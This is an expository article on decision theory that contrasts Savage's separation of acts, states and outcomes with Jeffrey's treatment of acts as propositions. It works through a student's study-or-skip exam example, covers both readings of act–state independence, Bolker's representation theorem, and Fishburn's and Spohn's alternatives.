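# Acts as propositions: decision theory without act–state independence

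## States, acts and outcomes, and the assumption that they are independent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. In most versions, the agent should weigh how good each possible result of an act would be by how likely that result is. The versions differ over which things have probabilities. The best known comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. Savage's agent assigns probabilities to facts about the world but not to its own acts. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed treating acts as things that can be true or false, so that the agent can assign probabilities to them too. Part of the motive was a difficulty in Savage's theory, which an example about an exam illustrates.

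### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, measured by a probability. It is 1 for what the agent is certain is true, 0 for what the agent is certain is false, and in between for everything else. An agent can use credences to form estimates. In *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum imagines a baseball fan who is 30% confident that a batter will get one hit tonight, 20% confident of two and 50% confident of three. Multiplying each number of hits by its credence and adding the results gives 2.2, the average the fan should expect over many such games.

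Utility is a numerical measure of how much the agent values an outcome. Money does not always measure this accurately. Suppose someone is stranded at night with no cash and needs exactly one dollar for the bus. They might sensibly take a dollar from a stranger rather than a coin flip for $2.02, although the flip is worth $1.01 on average. Titelbaum explains the preference by giving the first dollar a utility of 100 and the $2.02 a utility of 102, so the flip has an expected utility of only 51. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences. The usual advice is to choose an act whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other.

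The object of a credence is a proposition, a way things might be that is either true or false. Logicians often model a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is a complete way for everything to be. "Not" then takes the worlds outside a set, "and" takes the overlap of two sets, and "or" takes all the worlds in either. A collection of propositions closed under these three operations is an algebra, and a probability function assigns numbers to its members.

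Statisticians usually speak of events instead of propositions, but the difference is only in terminology, as *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* notes in describing Savage's theory. Savage illustrates events with a dozen eggs, each of which is either rotten or not. The dozen has 2¹², or 4,096, possible full descriptions. The event that exactly one egg is rotten is a set of 12 of these descriptions, and the event that at least one is rotten is a set of 4,095.

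### Savage's three kinds of object

Savage defines a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". In practice, a state covers whatever matters to the decision and is not up to the agent. An outcome, which Savage calls a "consequence", is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns exactly one outcome to every state.

Savage's example is an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl is the function that yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. Savage identifies the act with this function, so two acts with the same outcome in every state are the same act.

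Savage anticipates the objection that his omelet example is too simple for real decisions. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, there are four states instead of two, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. If a ruined omelet would force a second decision about breakfast, the list of acts should also include "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Savage puts uncertainty into the states and later choices into the acts, so the states do not include what the agent will choose to do.

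With finitely many states, the expected utility of an act *f* is

U(*f*) = Σ P(*s*) · u(*f*(*s*)),

where the sum runs over the states *s*, P(*s*) is the agent's credence in the state, *f*(*s*) is the outcome of the act in that state, and u is the utility of that outcome. Each kind of object has its own job. The agent has preferences among acts, credences about states (and events, which are sets of states), and basic values for outcomes. Nothing in the formula is a probability of an act.

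### The student who would rather not study

In *Lecture 3*, Briggs (2014) describes a student who has an exam next week and would like to go to a blues festival instead of studying. She thinks she has a 60% chance of passing. Her utilities are as follows.

| | Pass (0.6) | Fail (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Skip studying | 5 | −5 |
| Study | 3 | −7 |

Savage's formula gives skipping 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = 1, and studying 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−7) = −1, so she should go to the festival. She did not need the 0.6 to work this out, because she is better off having skipped whether she passes or fails. Decision theorists say that skipping dominates studying, meaning it has the better outcome in every state. For any probability *p* of passing, the formula gives skipping 10*p* − 5 and studying 10*p* − 7, so skipping is always better by 2.

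The student's reasoning is clearly mistaken, at least if studying does any good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that she ignores the effect of studying on the probability of passing. She compares the two acts within each column, although her act helps determine which column she ends up in. In the extreme case where she will pass if she studies and fail if she does not, she is choosing between 3 and −5. The dominance argument never compares these two cells because they are in different columns. In less extreme cases, since the festival is worth 2 units to her and passing is worth 10, studying is the better choice if it raises her chance of passing by more than 0.2.

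The 0.6 is also questionable. If her chance of passing is high with study and low without it, then 0.6 can only be an average of the two, weighted by how likely she is to study. A friend betting on her result could reasonably use that average, but it belongs in neither row of the table, because each row covers the case where she definitely does one thing.

Titelbaum finds the same bad argument in Shakespeare's *Henry V*, where the king does not want reinforcements. He reasons that if the English are to die, there are enough of them already, and if they are to live, fewer men means more honour for each. Jeffrey's own example, which Titelbaum also reports, is a nation deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons. Both war and peace are worse with the weapons than without them, so not acquiring them is dominant. A believer in deterrence will reply that arming makes war less likely, and a dominance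 argument cannot refute that claim.

### Two readings of independence

Savage's reply to the student is that she picked the wrong states. States must be independent of acts, so passing and failing cannot be the columns of her table. This assumption is called act–state independence, and which states it rules out depends on what "independent" means.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* separates three senses. A state and an act are logically independent if every combination of the two is possible. The student's table passes that test, since she might study and fail or skip and pass, so logical independence is plainly not enough. A state S is probabilistically independent of an act A if the agent's credence in S given A equals her credence in S:

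P(S | A) = P(S), where P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A).

A state S is causally independent of an act A if whether the agent does A has no influence on whether S is true. Dorst reports in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper made this notion more precise. On their definition, a state is causally independent of the choice between A and B exactly when "it would hold if A were done" and "it would hold if B were done" are both true or both false.

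When studying helps, the student's columns fail both the probabilistic and the causal test of independence. But events can be probabilistically dependent without either affecting the other. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will too, though the first toss has no effect on the second. Suppose the exam covers only last year's material and a week of revision makes no difference to the result. Conscientious students learned the material at the time, and they are also the ones who revise. Studying is then evidence of passing but doesn't help the student pass. The student's table is sound on the causal reading, so she may as well go to the festival, but it is still faulty on the probabilistic reading because its columns depend on its rows.

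Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, attributes both readings to Savage, writing that the states must be causally and probabilistically independent of the act. Titelbaum says only that acts and states must be independent, and credits Jeffrey's theory with giving the notion a precise meaning. Savage's formal theory does little to settle which reading he intended, because the probabilistic one cannot be written down in it. Writing "P(pass | study) = P(pass)" requires a probability for studying and one for passing and studying together, but Savage's framework assigns probabilities only to sets of states. Studying is a function from states to outcomes, so it cannot have a probability in this framework. Briggs also concludes that the framework has no good way to represent independence if the notion is probabilistic.

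Adding "the student studies" to the descriptions of the states would not help. Every act has to yield an outcome in every state, so skipping would need an outcome in states where she studies.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, states the restriction more exactly. Savage's framework implicitly contains probabilities for outcomes relative to acts. The probability that skipping leads to fun and success is the probability of the states that the function "skip" maps to that outcome, here 0.6. The probability that studying leads to boredom and success comes from the same states, so it is also 0.6. The probabilities of outcomes under every act must come from a single distribution over states. Spohn objects that an agent's actual credences need not have this structure, and that in many simple situations it is hard to find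 states that would produce it.

The causal reading fares somewhat better. The formula does not express it either, but it can serve as an instruction to whoever draws up the table to let the columns describe only what the acts cannot affect, which requires no probabilities for acts. This can be hard to do, though. Bradley considers someone deciding whether to buy health insurance, with good health and poor health as the states. Insured people may take less care of themselves, so the states depend on the acts. To restore independence, the buyer would have to replace the two health states with combinations of all the genetic, environmental and historical factors that mediate between buying insurance and staying well. Few buyers could list these, let alone assign them credences. Those who want to keep acts separate from states have proposed repairs that require less of the agent, but they cannot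 use the student's two-column table as it stands.

Bradley's example also exposes a related assumption, that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs. The same income may matter more to someone who is sick, because they have to pay for help, or less, because there is less they can enjoy. Savage, who built the theory, had misgivings about both assumptions. In his 1967 paper *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability*, he asked whether it was "good, or even possible" to insist on a usage in which, as Spohn quotes him, "acts are without influence on events and events without influence on well-being". This does not retract either assumption, but the word "possible" suggests that he was worried about more than inconvenience.

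### Frameworks and decision rules

"Savage's theory" and "Jeffrey's theory" can each refer to a framework or a decision rule, and arguments about acts and states often switch between the two meanings. A framework specifies which things have probabilities and which have values. A decision rule picks out the act to choose, given those probabilities and values. Savage's framework gives probabilities to events and utilities to outcomes, and represents acts as functions. Jeffrey's framework puts acts, states and outcomes into one algebra of propositions, all of which can have both a probability and a value.

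The two best known rules differ on the student whose revision is only a sign of passing. Under the evidential rule, she should count everything that her act is evidence for, including the good memory of last year's lectures that revising would indicate. Under the causal rule, she should count only the expected effects of her act. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces this difference to the two readings of independence: requiring the columns to be probabilistically independent of the acts leads to the evidential rule, and requiring causal independence leads to the causal one.

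Jeffrey's framework need not be paired with the evidential rule, although Jeffrey first proposed them together, and Savage's need not be paired with the causal rule. In 1999 the philosopher James Joyce proved a general theorem that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, yields either rule depending on how one interprets the probabilities in the expected utility formula. Bradley, like Jeffrey, defines belief and desire on one algebra of propositions, and then derives a form of causal decision theory within an extension of it.

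A person can accept acts as propositions and reject the evidential rule, so an objection to the rule does not by itself count against the framework. A person can also reject the framework for reasons other than the rule. Spohn compares only models in which the agent should maximise expected utility, and he does not object to that advice. He rejects Jeffrey's model because it contains probabilities for the agent's own acts, which he thinks no adequate model of a decision can contain.

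## Jeffrey's proposal: acts as propositions in the same algebra

In Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965, revised 1983), "the student studies" and "the student passes" are both propositions, so each has a probability, as does "the student studies and passes". Each also has a desirability, which measures how much the agent would welcome its being true. Skyrms writes in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990) that Jeffrey wanted to handle, without using causal concepts, decisions in which the states depend on the acts.

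Jeffrey's possible worlds include what the agent does, which Savage's states leave out. In *Decision*, Jeffrey explains that each world represents a particular choice together with a particular state of the rest of nature.

### The desirability formula

A partition is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true, such as "pass" and "fail". For any proposition A with a probability above zero, and any partition S₁, …, Sₙ, Jeffrey's formula is

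U(A) = Σ U(A and Sᵢ) · P(Sᵢ | A).

The desirability of A is the average desirability of the ways A could be true, weighted by how likely each is if A is true. Jeffrey's formula therefore uses the weights P(S | A), which can differ between acts, whereas Savage's uses P(S) for every act.

The student with an exam next week can now use the columns that Savage's theory rules out. Suppose her credence in passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.3 if she skips, and she thinks she is equally likely to study or skip. The values of the four combinations are the same as before.

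| | Pass | Fail | Desirability of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study (0.5) | value 3, credence 0.45 | value −7, credence 0.05 | 2 |
| Skip (0.5) | value 5, credence 0.15 | value −5, credence 0.35 | −2 |

U(study) = 3 × 0.9 + (−7) × 0.1 = 2

U(skip) = 5 × 0.3 + (−5) × 0.7 = −2

So she should study. Skipping is still better by 2 in each column, but conditional on studying, most of her credence is on the better column. Her overall credence in passing is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6, the same as at the start.

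The same formula gives "study or skip" a desirability of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0, since she is equally likely to do either. This is how good her prospects look before she has made up her mind. Passing has a desirability too, although she cannot simply choose to pass. If she passes, she has most likely studied, so U(pass) = (0.45 × 3 + 0.15 × 5) / 0.6 = 3.5. As Jeffrey points out, people can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that they cannot affect the weather.

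Desirability therefore depends on what tends to accompany a proposition, which can make preferences look odd. Jeffrey imagines someone who prefers death to dishonour and intends to die if dishonoured. On Jeffrey's numbers, being dead tomorrow has a desirability of 0.5 and being dishonoured today has −2.9. Yet this person also prefers avoiding death (6.8) to avoiding dishonour (5.5), because someone who is still alive tomorrow has almost certainly not been dishonoured, while someone who avoids dishonour may well be dead for another reason.

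"Or" also behaves differently from a gamble at fixed odds. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, would rather receive a billion Canadian dollars than have fine weather next week, but prefers "nuclear war or fine weather" to "nuclear war or a billion dollars". Fine weather is quite likely, so if the first disjunction is true, the weather is probably fine. The billion dollars is so unlikely that if the second is true, there has probably been a war. In a gamble, someone could fix the probability of the prize in advance, but in Jeffrey's theory each proposition already has its own probability.

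### Finer and coarser descriptions

The student could describe her decision in more detail. Suppose a pass can be either a distinction, worth 5 to her, or a bare pass, worth 2. If she studies, her credence is 0.3 in a distinction and 0.6 in a bare pass. Passing then contributes 0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.7 to U(study). It contributed the same amount in the coarser table, 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so U(study) is still 2.

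This works for any partition. Suppose that S divides into S₁ and S₂. Applying the formula to "A and S" gives

U(A and S) = U(A and S₁) · P(S₁ | A and S) + U(A and S₂) · P(S₂ | A and S).

The formula for U(A) multiplies the left-hand side by P(S | A). Multiplying the right-hand side by the same number turns P(S₁ | A and S) into P(S₁ | A), and likewise for S₂. Replacing the term for S with the finer partition's terms for S₁ and S₂ therefore leaves the total unchanged. Any two partitions have a common refinement, formed by combining their members, so all partitions give the same U(A).

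Savage's theory requires more care than Jeffrey's about the detail in which outcomes are described. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, give the example of choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so "I drink lemonade" is too vague to be one of Savage's outcomes, which must have the same value in every state. In Jeffrey's theory the proposition needs no more detail, because its desirability is an average over hot and cold days. Jeffrey has no category of final outcomes whose value is basic while everything else has only an expected value.

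The invariance holds only if all the numbers come from the same probability and desirability functions. A real student might guess that passing after study is worth 3, then think about distinctions and realise she should have said 4. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) studies agents that revise their values in roughly this way, by dividing coarse propositions into finer ones as their understanding develops. The paper uses Jeffrey's framework partly because it allows such divisions.

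### When Jeffrey's formula agrees with Savage's

If P(S | A) = P(S) for every member of the partition, the formula becomes

U(A) = Σ U(A and Sᵢ) · P(Sᵢ).

This is Savage's formula, with U(A and S) in place of the utility of the act's outcome in that state. Probabilistic independence is thus a special case in Jeffrey's theory, and the agent can check for it by comparing two of her credences.

Suppose that the student replaces pass and fail with three states that describe how she would respond to revision. Her credence is 0.3 that she would pass either way, 0.6 that she would pass only if she studied, and 0.1 that she would fail either way. If these credences stay the same whichever act she supposes herself to perform, Savage's formula gives

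U(study) = 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × (−7) = 2

U(skip) = 0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.

Jeffrey's formula gave the same scores with the simpler columns. His theory permits the three new states but does not require anyone to find them.

The agreement depends on the three credences being independent of the act. If revision were only a sign that the student had learned the material last year, her conditional credences could still be 0.9 and 0.3, and Jeffrey's formula would still give 2 and −2. The evidential rule tells her to choose the act with the highest desirability, which is revising, but opponents of the rule think she should skip revision in this case.

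When the columns are independent of the acts, dominance reasoning is safe again, because the same weights apply to both rows. Steele and Stefánsson argue that Savage's sure-thing principle is also reasonable only if acts and states are probabilistically independent. According to this principle, if two acts have the same outcome when some event occurs, replacing that outcome with another in both acts should not change which act the agent prefers.

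To see why, suppose that passing the exam is worth 5 whether or not the student studied, and that the values of failing are unchanged. Studying then scores 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 7 = 3.8, and skipping still scores −2. Now suppose that passing would commit her to a career she dreads, so it is worth −10 either way. Studying then scores −9.7 and skipping −6.5. Only the value of passing has changed, but she should now prefer skipping to studying, because studying makes passing more likely.

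### Why the act's own probability cancels

The student's credence that she will study is an act credence, a credence about one of the acts she is now choosing among. It appears in the table, but it has no effect on how the acts compare. Writing P(S | A) as P(S and A) / P(A) gives

U(study) = [3 × P(study and pass) − 7 × P(study and fail)] / P(study) = (1.35 − 0.35) / 0.5 = 2.

If she thought it only 10% likely that she would study, with the same conditional credences, the two joint probabilities would fall to 0.09 and 0.01. The calculation would be (0.27 − 0.07) / 0.1, which is still 2, because the numerator and denominator both shrink to a fifth of what they were. Being confident that she will study therefore doesn't give her a reason to study.

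Other values do change. Her credence in passing falls from 0.6 to 0.36, and the desirability of "study or skip" falls from 0 to −1.6, because she now expects to do the worse thing. In Jeffrey's account of ordinary deliberation, the probabilities of the acts change as the agent makes up her mind, while the probabilities of the states given each act stay fixed. Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can have credences about her own acts. If she can, those credences do not bias the comparison between acts as long as they are above zero and the conditional credences stay fixed.

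### What makes a proposition an act

Jeffrey defines an act, in words that Skyrms quotes, as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". By this definition, studying is an act but passing is not. The algebra does not distinguish acts from other propositions; as Steele and Stefánsson observe, only their content does. An act cannot be identified by its probability and desirability either, since sunshine tomorrow could have exactly the same values as studying.

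Someone applying the theory therefore has to supply a list of which propositions count as acts. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* includes this list in its description of a decision, along with the possibilities the agent entertains and the agent's credences and values.

Skyrms points out that drawing up the list of acts takes causal judgement, because it involves deciding what the agent can bring about. This qualifies Jeffrey's claim, quoted by Herrmann, that the theory's principal virtue is that it makes "no use of the notion of a gamble or of any ...". The formula contains only probabilities and desirabilities, but the advice to choose the act with the highest desirability uses the word "act", which depends on a causal notion. Still, Jeffrey's theory requires less causal knowledge than Savage's does when independence means causal independence. The student has to know that she can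 study if she wants to, but she need not find a set of states that her studying would not affect.

The definition also lets in too much. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1981 that an agent's options form a partition, and that they are the most specific propositions the agent can make true at will. Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *What are our options?* that someone who can raise a hand at will can, by raising it, also make it true that "I raise my hand and Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon". This is more specific than "I raise my hand", so on Lewis's definition raising a hand would not be an option.

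Adding Caesar is harmless for someone certain of the history, since it changes neither the probability nor the desirability of raising a hand. But suppose next week's exam is easy and the student doesn't know this. If she studies, she will make it true that she studies for an easy exam. If this counted as one of her acts, it would probably score higher than studying, and the theory would recommend it. She could only follow that recommendation by studying and hoping the exam is easy. The list of acts should therefore contain "study" and "skip" but not their conjunctions with facts she doesn't control, though those conjunctions remain in the algebra.

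Whether something is an act can also change with time. Skyrms notes that in a series of decisions, the same choice can be first a consequence, then an act, and then part of the state of the world. When the student enrols on the course, her later revision is a consequence she might consider. This week it is an act, and on the day of the exam it is a fact about the past. In Jeffrey's framework it is the same proposition throughout, and the only changes are in her credence in it and whether it is on the list of acts.

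### Translating Savage's acts into propositions

Jeffrey might seem to need a way to turn Savage's functions into propositions, and he once suggested using a conjunction of conditionals. An act that yields O₁ in state S₁ and O₂ in state S₂ would become "if S₁ then O₁, and if S₂ then O₂". These are material conditionals, which are true whenever the "if" part is false or the "then" part is true.

In *Overlapping acts*, Schwarz discusses James Joyce's 1999 objection to this suggestion. Suppose the sixth egg in Savage's omelet example is good. By breaking it into the bowl, the cook makes it true that "if the egg is good, there is a six-egg omelet, and if it is rotten, the cook wins the lottery". The second half is true because the egg is not rotten. Any other prize could replace the lottery, so the cook could make any number of such conjunctions true. Joyce concluded that acts cannot be conjunctions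 of this kind.

Schwarz replies that the example causes trouble only if everything the agent can make true counts as an available act, and that there are independent reasons to reject that assumption. One could represent acts as conjunctions without counting the lottery conjunction as an available act.

Schwarz finds a more serious problem in theories that, like Jeffrey's, use probabilities conditional on acts. This table gives the agent's credence in each combination of act and state.

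| | S₁ | S₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | O₁ (0.1) | O₂ (0.4) |
| Act B | O₁ (0.4) | O₃ (0.1) |

Given act A, the probability of O₂ is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If we replace A with "if S₁ then O₁, and if S₂ then O₂", the probability changes. This conjunction is true in both cells of the top row, where the agent does A, but it is also true when the agent does B in S₁, since O₁ occurs there and S₂ is false. The conjunction has probability 0.9, so the probability of O₂ given the conjunction is 0.4 / 0.9, or 4/9.

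Jeffrey's theory does not need the translation, because "The student studies" is already a proposition. The conditional credences, rather than the proposition itself, supply the information about what would happen in each state.

### What preferences leave open

The calculations so far began with the student's credences and values. Decision theorists often start instead from an agent's preferences and show that the agent must act as if guided by certain probabilities and utilities. Savage proved a theorem of this kind that yields a unique probability function. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem for Jeffrey's framework and discussed its interpretation in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

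Bolker's agent ranks every proposition in the algebra except the impossible one. The algebra must be atomless, meaning that every possible proposition divides into more specific ones. Steele and Stefánsson justify this by noting that one can always add the result of another coin toss. The algebra must also satisfy a technical condition called completeness, and the ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous. Two further conditions are distinctive:

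- **Averaging:** if A and B are incompatible, "A or B" ranks between them, or level with both if they are level with each other.
- **Impartiality:** suppose that A and B are incompatible and equally good. Join each with some C that is better or worse than they are and incompatible with both. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", the same must hold for every other such C.

Averaging is easy to accept, because a proposition that could come true in a good way or a bad way should be no better than the good way and no worse than the bad one. Impartiality concerns a test of whether the agent thinks A and B equally likely. If C is better than both and B is more likely than A, then "A or C" gives the better chance of C, so the agent should prefer it. Impartiality requires that the result of the test be the same whichever C is used. Jeffrey did not claim that this condition was obvious, and wrote that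 "the axiom is there because we need it".

A ranking that meets all these conditions has a probability function P and a desirability function U that represent it, but they may not be the only ones. As Herrmann sets out the result, another probability function P′ can represent the same ranking if, for some numbers *c* and *d*,

P′(A) = P(A) · (*c* · U(A) + *d*),

provided that P′ is positive for every possible proposition and gives the certain proposition a probability of 1. The desirabilities change to match:

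U′(A) = (*a* · U(A) + *b*) / (*c* · U(A) + *d*), where *ad* − *bc* > 0.

The exam example shows how much freedom this leaves. To fit it into an atomless algebra, suppose the student does not care about any further detail within the four cells, so that every way of studying and passing is worth 3, and likewise for the other cells. Take *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.1 and *d* = 1, so that P′ = P(1 + 0.1U). The new probabilities add to 1 because "study or skip", which is certain, has desirability 0. They are all positive because nothing is worth less than −7.

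| | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study and pass | 0.45 | 3 | 0.585 | 2.31 |
| Study and fail | 0.05 | −7 | 0.015 | −23.33 |
| Skip and pass | 0.15 | 5 | 0.225 | 3.33 |
| Skip and fail | 0.35 | −5 | 0.175 | −10 |

In each row, probability times desirability is the same under both descriptions, apart from rounding. The new description raises the probability of good results and lowers that of bad ones, while lowering the desirability of both. Studying then has a desirability of 1.67 and skipping −2.5. Since U′ = U / (1 + 0.1U) increases with U over this range, the ranking of all propositions in the algebra is unchanged.

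The credences, however, are different. P′(study) is 0.6 instead of 0.5. P′(pass | study) is 0.585 / 0.6 = 0.975 instead of 0.9, and P′(pass | skip) is 0.225 / 0.4 = 0.5625 instead of 0.3. The student's preferences therefore fit both a description on which she thinks she will probably fail if she skips and one on which she thinks she will probably pass.

The same transformation can also remove independence. Suppose instead that her credence in passing is 0.6 whichever act she performs, so that passing is independent of studying under P. She is still equally likely, by her own estimate, to study or skip, and the four values are unchanged. Studying is then worth −1 and skipping 1, so "study or skip" is again worth 0 and the transformation applies. Her new credence in passing is 0.39 / 0.45, or about 0.87, if she studies, and 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82, if she skips. Passing is therefore no longer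 independent of studying under P′, and her ranking gives no reason to prefer P to P′ or the reverse.

Jeffrey's framework, unlike Savage's, can therefore express the claim that an act and a state are probabilistically independent, but an agent's preferences may not determine whether the claim is true. Savage's unique probability function does not determine this either. Steele and Stefánsson argue that because the sure-thing principle is plausible only when acts and states are independent, the modeller must already know which states the agent regards as independent of the acts. That information is part of what Savage's theorem was supposed to recover from preferences.

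How much this matters depends on what one thinks credences are. Steele and Stefánsson suggest it may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, since economists tend to distrust talk of beliefs that choices cannot reveal. Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right on this point, because we should not expect reasonable conditions on preferences to fix every credence. A student who can simply report that she gives herself a 30% chance of passing without study has ruled out P′. For those who do want a unique probability, Steele and Stefánsson, and also Herrmann, list several additions, each of which is sufficient: desirabilities with no upper or lower bound, suitable conditions on the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely or equally likely, or preferences that also cover "if … then" propositions and satisfy some further axioms.

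## The case for keeping acts out of the algebra

Studying changes the student's chance of passing, so "pass" and "fail" cannot serve as Savage's states. Jeffrey responded by making acts propositions with probabilities of their own. Someone who prefers to keep acts apart from states can agree about the exam and still resist this step, because results can also be made to depend on acts either by writing the dependence into the states or by giving each act its own probabilities for the results. Under both approaches, the student's acts get the same scores as under Jeffrey's formula, and studying scores highest.

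### States that say how results depend on acts

The student doesn't know whether she would pass if she studied, or whether she would pass if she skipped. A state can specify both, as the three states that replaced "pass" and "fail" in the last section did. Two acts with two possible results each give four possible combinations.

| State | Credence | If she studies | If she skips |
|---|---|---|---|
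| Pass either way | 0.3 | pass (3) | pass (5) |
| Pass only if she studies | 0.6 | pass (3) | fail (−5) |
| Pass only if she skips | 0 | fail (−7) | pass (5) |
| Fail either way | 0.1 | fail (−7) | fail (−5) |

She assigns zero credence to the added state, "pass only if she skips", because she is sure that revision cannot hurt, so Savage's formula still gives 2 and −2.

The method behind this table works for any decision. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn used it in 1964 and later described it in *Subjective Expected Utility*. It starts with the acts and the possible results and counts every function from acts to results as a state. Savage had done the reverse, starting with states and counting functions from states to outcomes as acts. Each of Fishburn's states removes all the uncertainty in the decision, and the agent's choice does not affect which state is true. If the student studies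 and passes, she learns that the true state is one of the first two rows, but her studying did not make it true.

The recipe also fits the way people deliberate. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if they performed each act. Each state in the table is one possible set of answers. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, argues that any one-person decision under uncertainty can take this form, and traces the idea through Gibbard and Harper to Jeffrey. If Schipper is right, dependence between acts and results never by itself requires abandoning Savage's framework.

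Defenders of separation can claim a further advantage in the case where revising is only a sign that the student learned the material last year. Her credence is then 0.6 in "pass either way" and 0.4 in "fail either way", and Savage's formula, like the causal rule, ranks skipping above revising, by 1 to −1. Skyrms holds that Savage's theory gives the right answers in such cases as long as the acts have no causal influence on the states. David Lewis's 1981 version of the causal rule uses states of much the same kind.

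### What the new states demand

The number of states is the number of results raised to the power of the number of acts. A student choosing among ten revision timetables, with five possible grades, would have 5¹⁰ states, or nearly ten million. Fishburn concedes that the construction is often very complex and says it is usually easier to start with states and build acts from them.

In practice, modellers keep only the states that seem relevant, but this can change the verdict on an agent's choices. Schipper illustrates this with Daniel Ellsberg's well-known puzzle. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Four bets each pay $100: A on red, B on green, C on red or blue, and D on green or blue. It seems reasonable to prefer A to B, and D to C. If the only states are the three colours, no credences can justify both preferences, because the first requires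 red to be more likely than green and the second requires the opposite.

With four bets and two possible payments, however, the recipe yields 16 states. Schipper imagines someone who expects 30 balls of each colour but also gives a little credence to a state the experimenter did not mention, in which A and D pay and B and C do not. If that state has the weight of one extra ball, the bets are worth about $34, $33, $66 and $67, so both preferences maximise expected winnings. A defender can count this in favour of the full list, since it reveals the assumptions behind the short one. But it also means an observer who doesn't know which states the agent has in mind cannot tell whether the agent's choices violate Savage's axioms.

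The new states also require credences that the decision doesn't need. The only probabilities that matter to the student's choice are her 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and her 0.3 chance if she doesn't. The credences in the table fit those two numbers, but so do 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0, and every set of credences in between. To choose among them, she would need a view on how likely it is that studying would make her fail an exam she would otherwise have passed, and that view would not affect the score of either act.

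Each state is, in effect, a conjunction of subjunctive conditionals, statements about what would happen if something were so. The student will perform only one of the two acts, so half of each state concerns something that never happens. Suppose the examiner tosses a coin to settle borderline papers. If the student skips, it is not obvious that there is any fact about how the coin would have landed had she studied, yet each state requires one. Spohn recommends that decision theorists "leave subjunctive conditionals and probabilities for them alone" unless the ordinary methods run into insoluble problems. He thinks they can do this without following Jeffrey, because another of Fishburn's models handles dependence more simply.

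### A probability function for each act

In that model there are acts, results and, for each act *f*, a separate probability function P*f* over the results. The expected utility of the act is

U(*f*) = Σ P*f*(*c*) · u(*c*),

where the sum runs over the results *c*. The student has one function for studying, which gives passing 0.9, and another for skipping, which gives it 0.3. The scores are once more 2 and −2.

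These numbers look like Jeffrey's conditional probabilities, but Jeffrey's P(pass | study) has P(study) as its denominator, so it requires studying to have a probability. In Fishburn's model, "study" only labels one of the functions, so it isn't a proposition and has no probability.

Jeffrey's theory made two changes to Savage's. It let the weights on the results vary with the act, and it put acts into the algebra with credences of their own. Fishburn's model makes only the first change, which is enough to solve the exam problem. So the student's mistake in her original table is not a reason to give acts probabilities.

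The model also drops Savage's assumption that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state. Spohn shows that any decision in Savage's form can be rewritten in Fishburn's by merging each state with the outcome it leads to. "Sick with a good income" and "well with a good income" then become two results with two values. Similarly, because studying is tedious, passing is worth 3 to the student if she studied and 5 if she did not, so the results have to be "pass after studying" and "pass after skipping". The act then appears both as a label and as part of the result. Jeffrey's theory avoids this duplication. Spohn also sketches a compromise that keeps acts in the algebra but removes their probabilities. It would differ from Fishburn's model only in minor ways, which suggests that an act can belong to the algebra without having a credence.

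Refusing credences to acts means refusing them to some other propositions too. If the student had an overall credence of 0.6 in passing, anyone who knew her two conditional figures could solve

0.6 = 0.9 · P(study) + 0.3 · (1 − P(study))

and find that P(study) = 0.5. Spohn draws the general conclusion that a model without act credences cannot contain unconditional credences in anything that depends on the acts. The student can have a credence that it will rain on the day of the exam, but not that she will pass, at least until she has decided whether to study. Nor can she assign an expected utility to "study or skip", which in Jeffrey's theory measured her prospects before she made up her mind. Spohn, who rejects act credences on other grounds, accepts these consequences.

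### The difficulty of measuring many probability functions

A theorem like Savage's for Fishburn's model would have to recover a family of probability functions from an agent's preferences, rather than a single function. Spohn suggests that this would be much harder than what Savage did.

Michael Balch and Fishburn outlined a way to do it in 1974. Each act has its own set of states, and the agent ranks lotteries whose prizes are pairs of an act and an event, such as "study, and the paper is easy". The lotteries have known odds, which provide a scale for measuring everything else. Spohn replies that choices depend only on the agent's own credences, so the known odds help only if the agent's credences already match them. The method therefore starts by assuming many of the agent's credences instead of deriving them all from preferences. Fishburn adds that the theory needs strong assumptions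 about which pairs are available for comparison.

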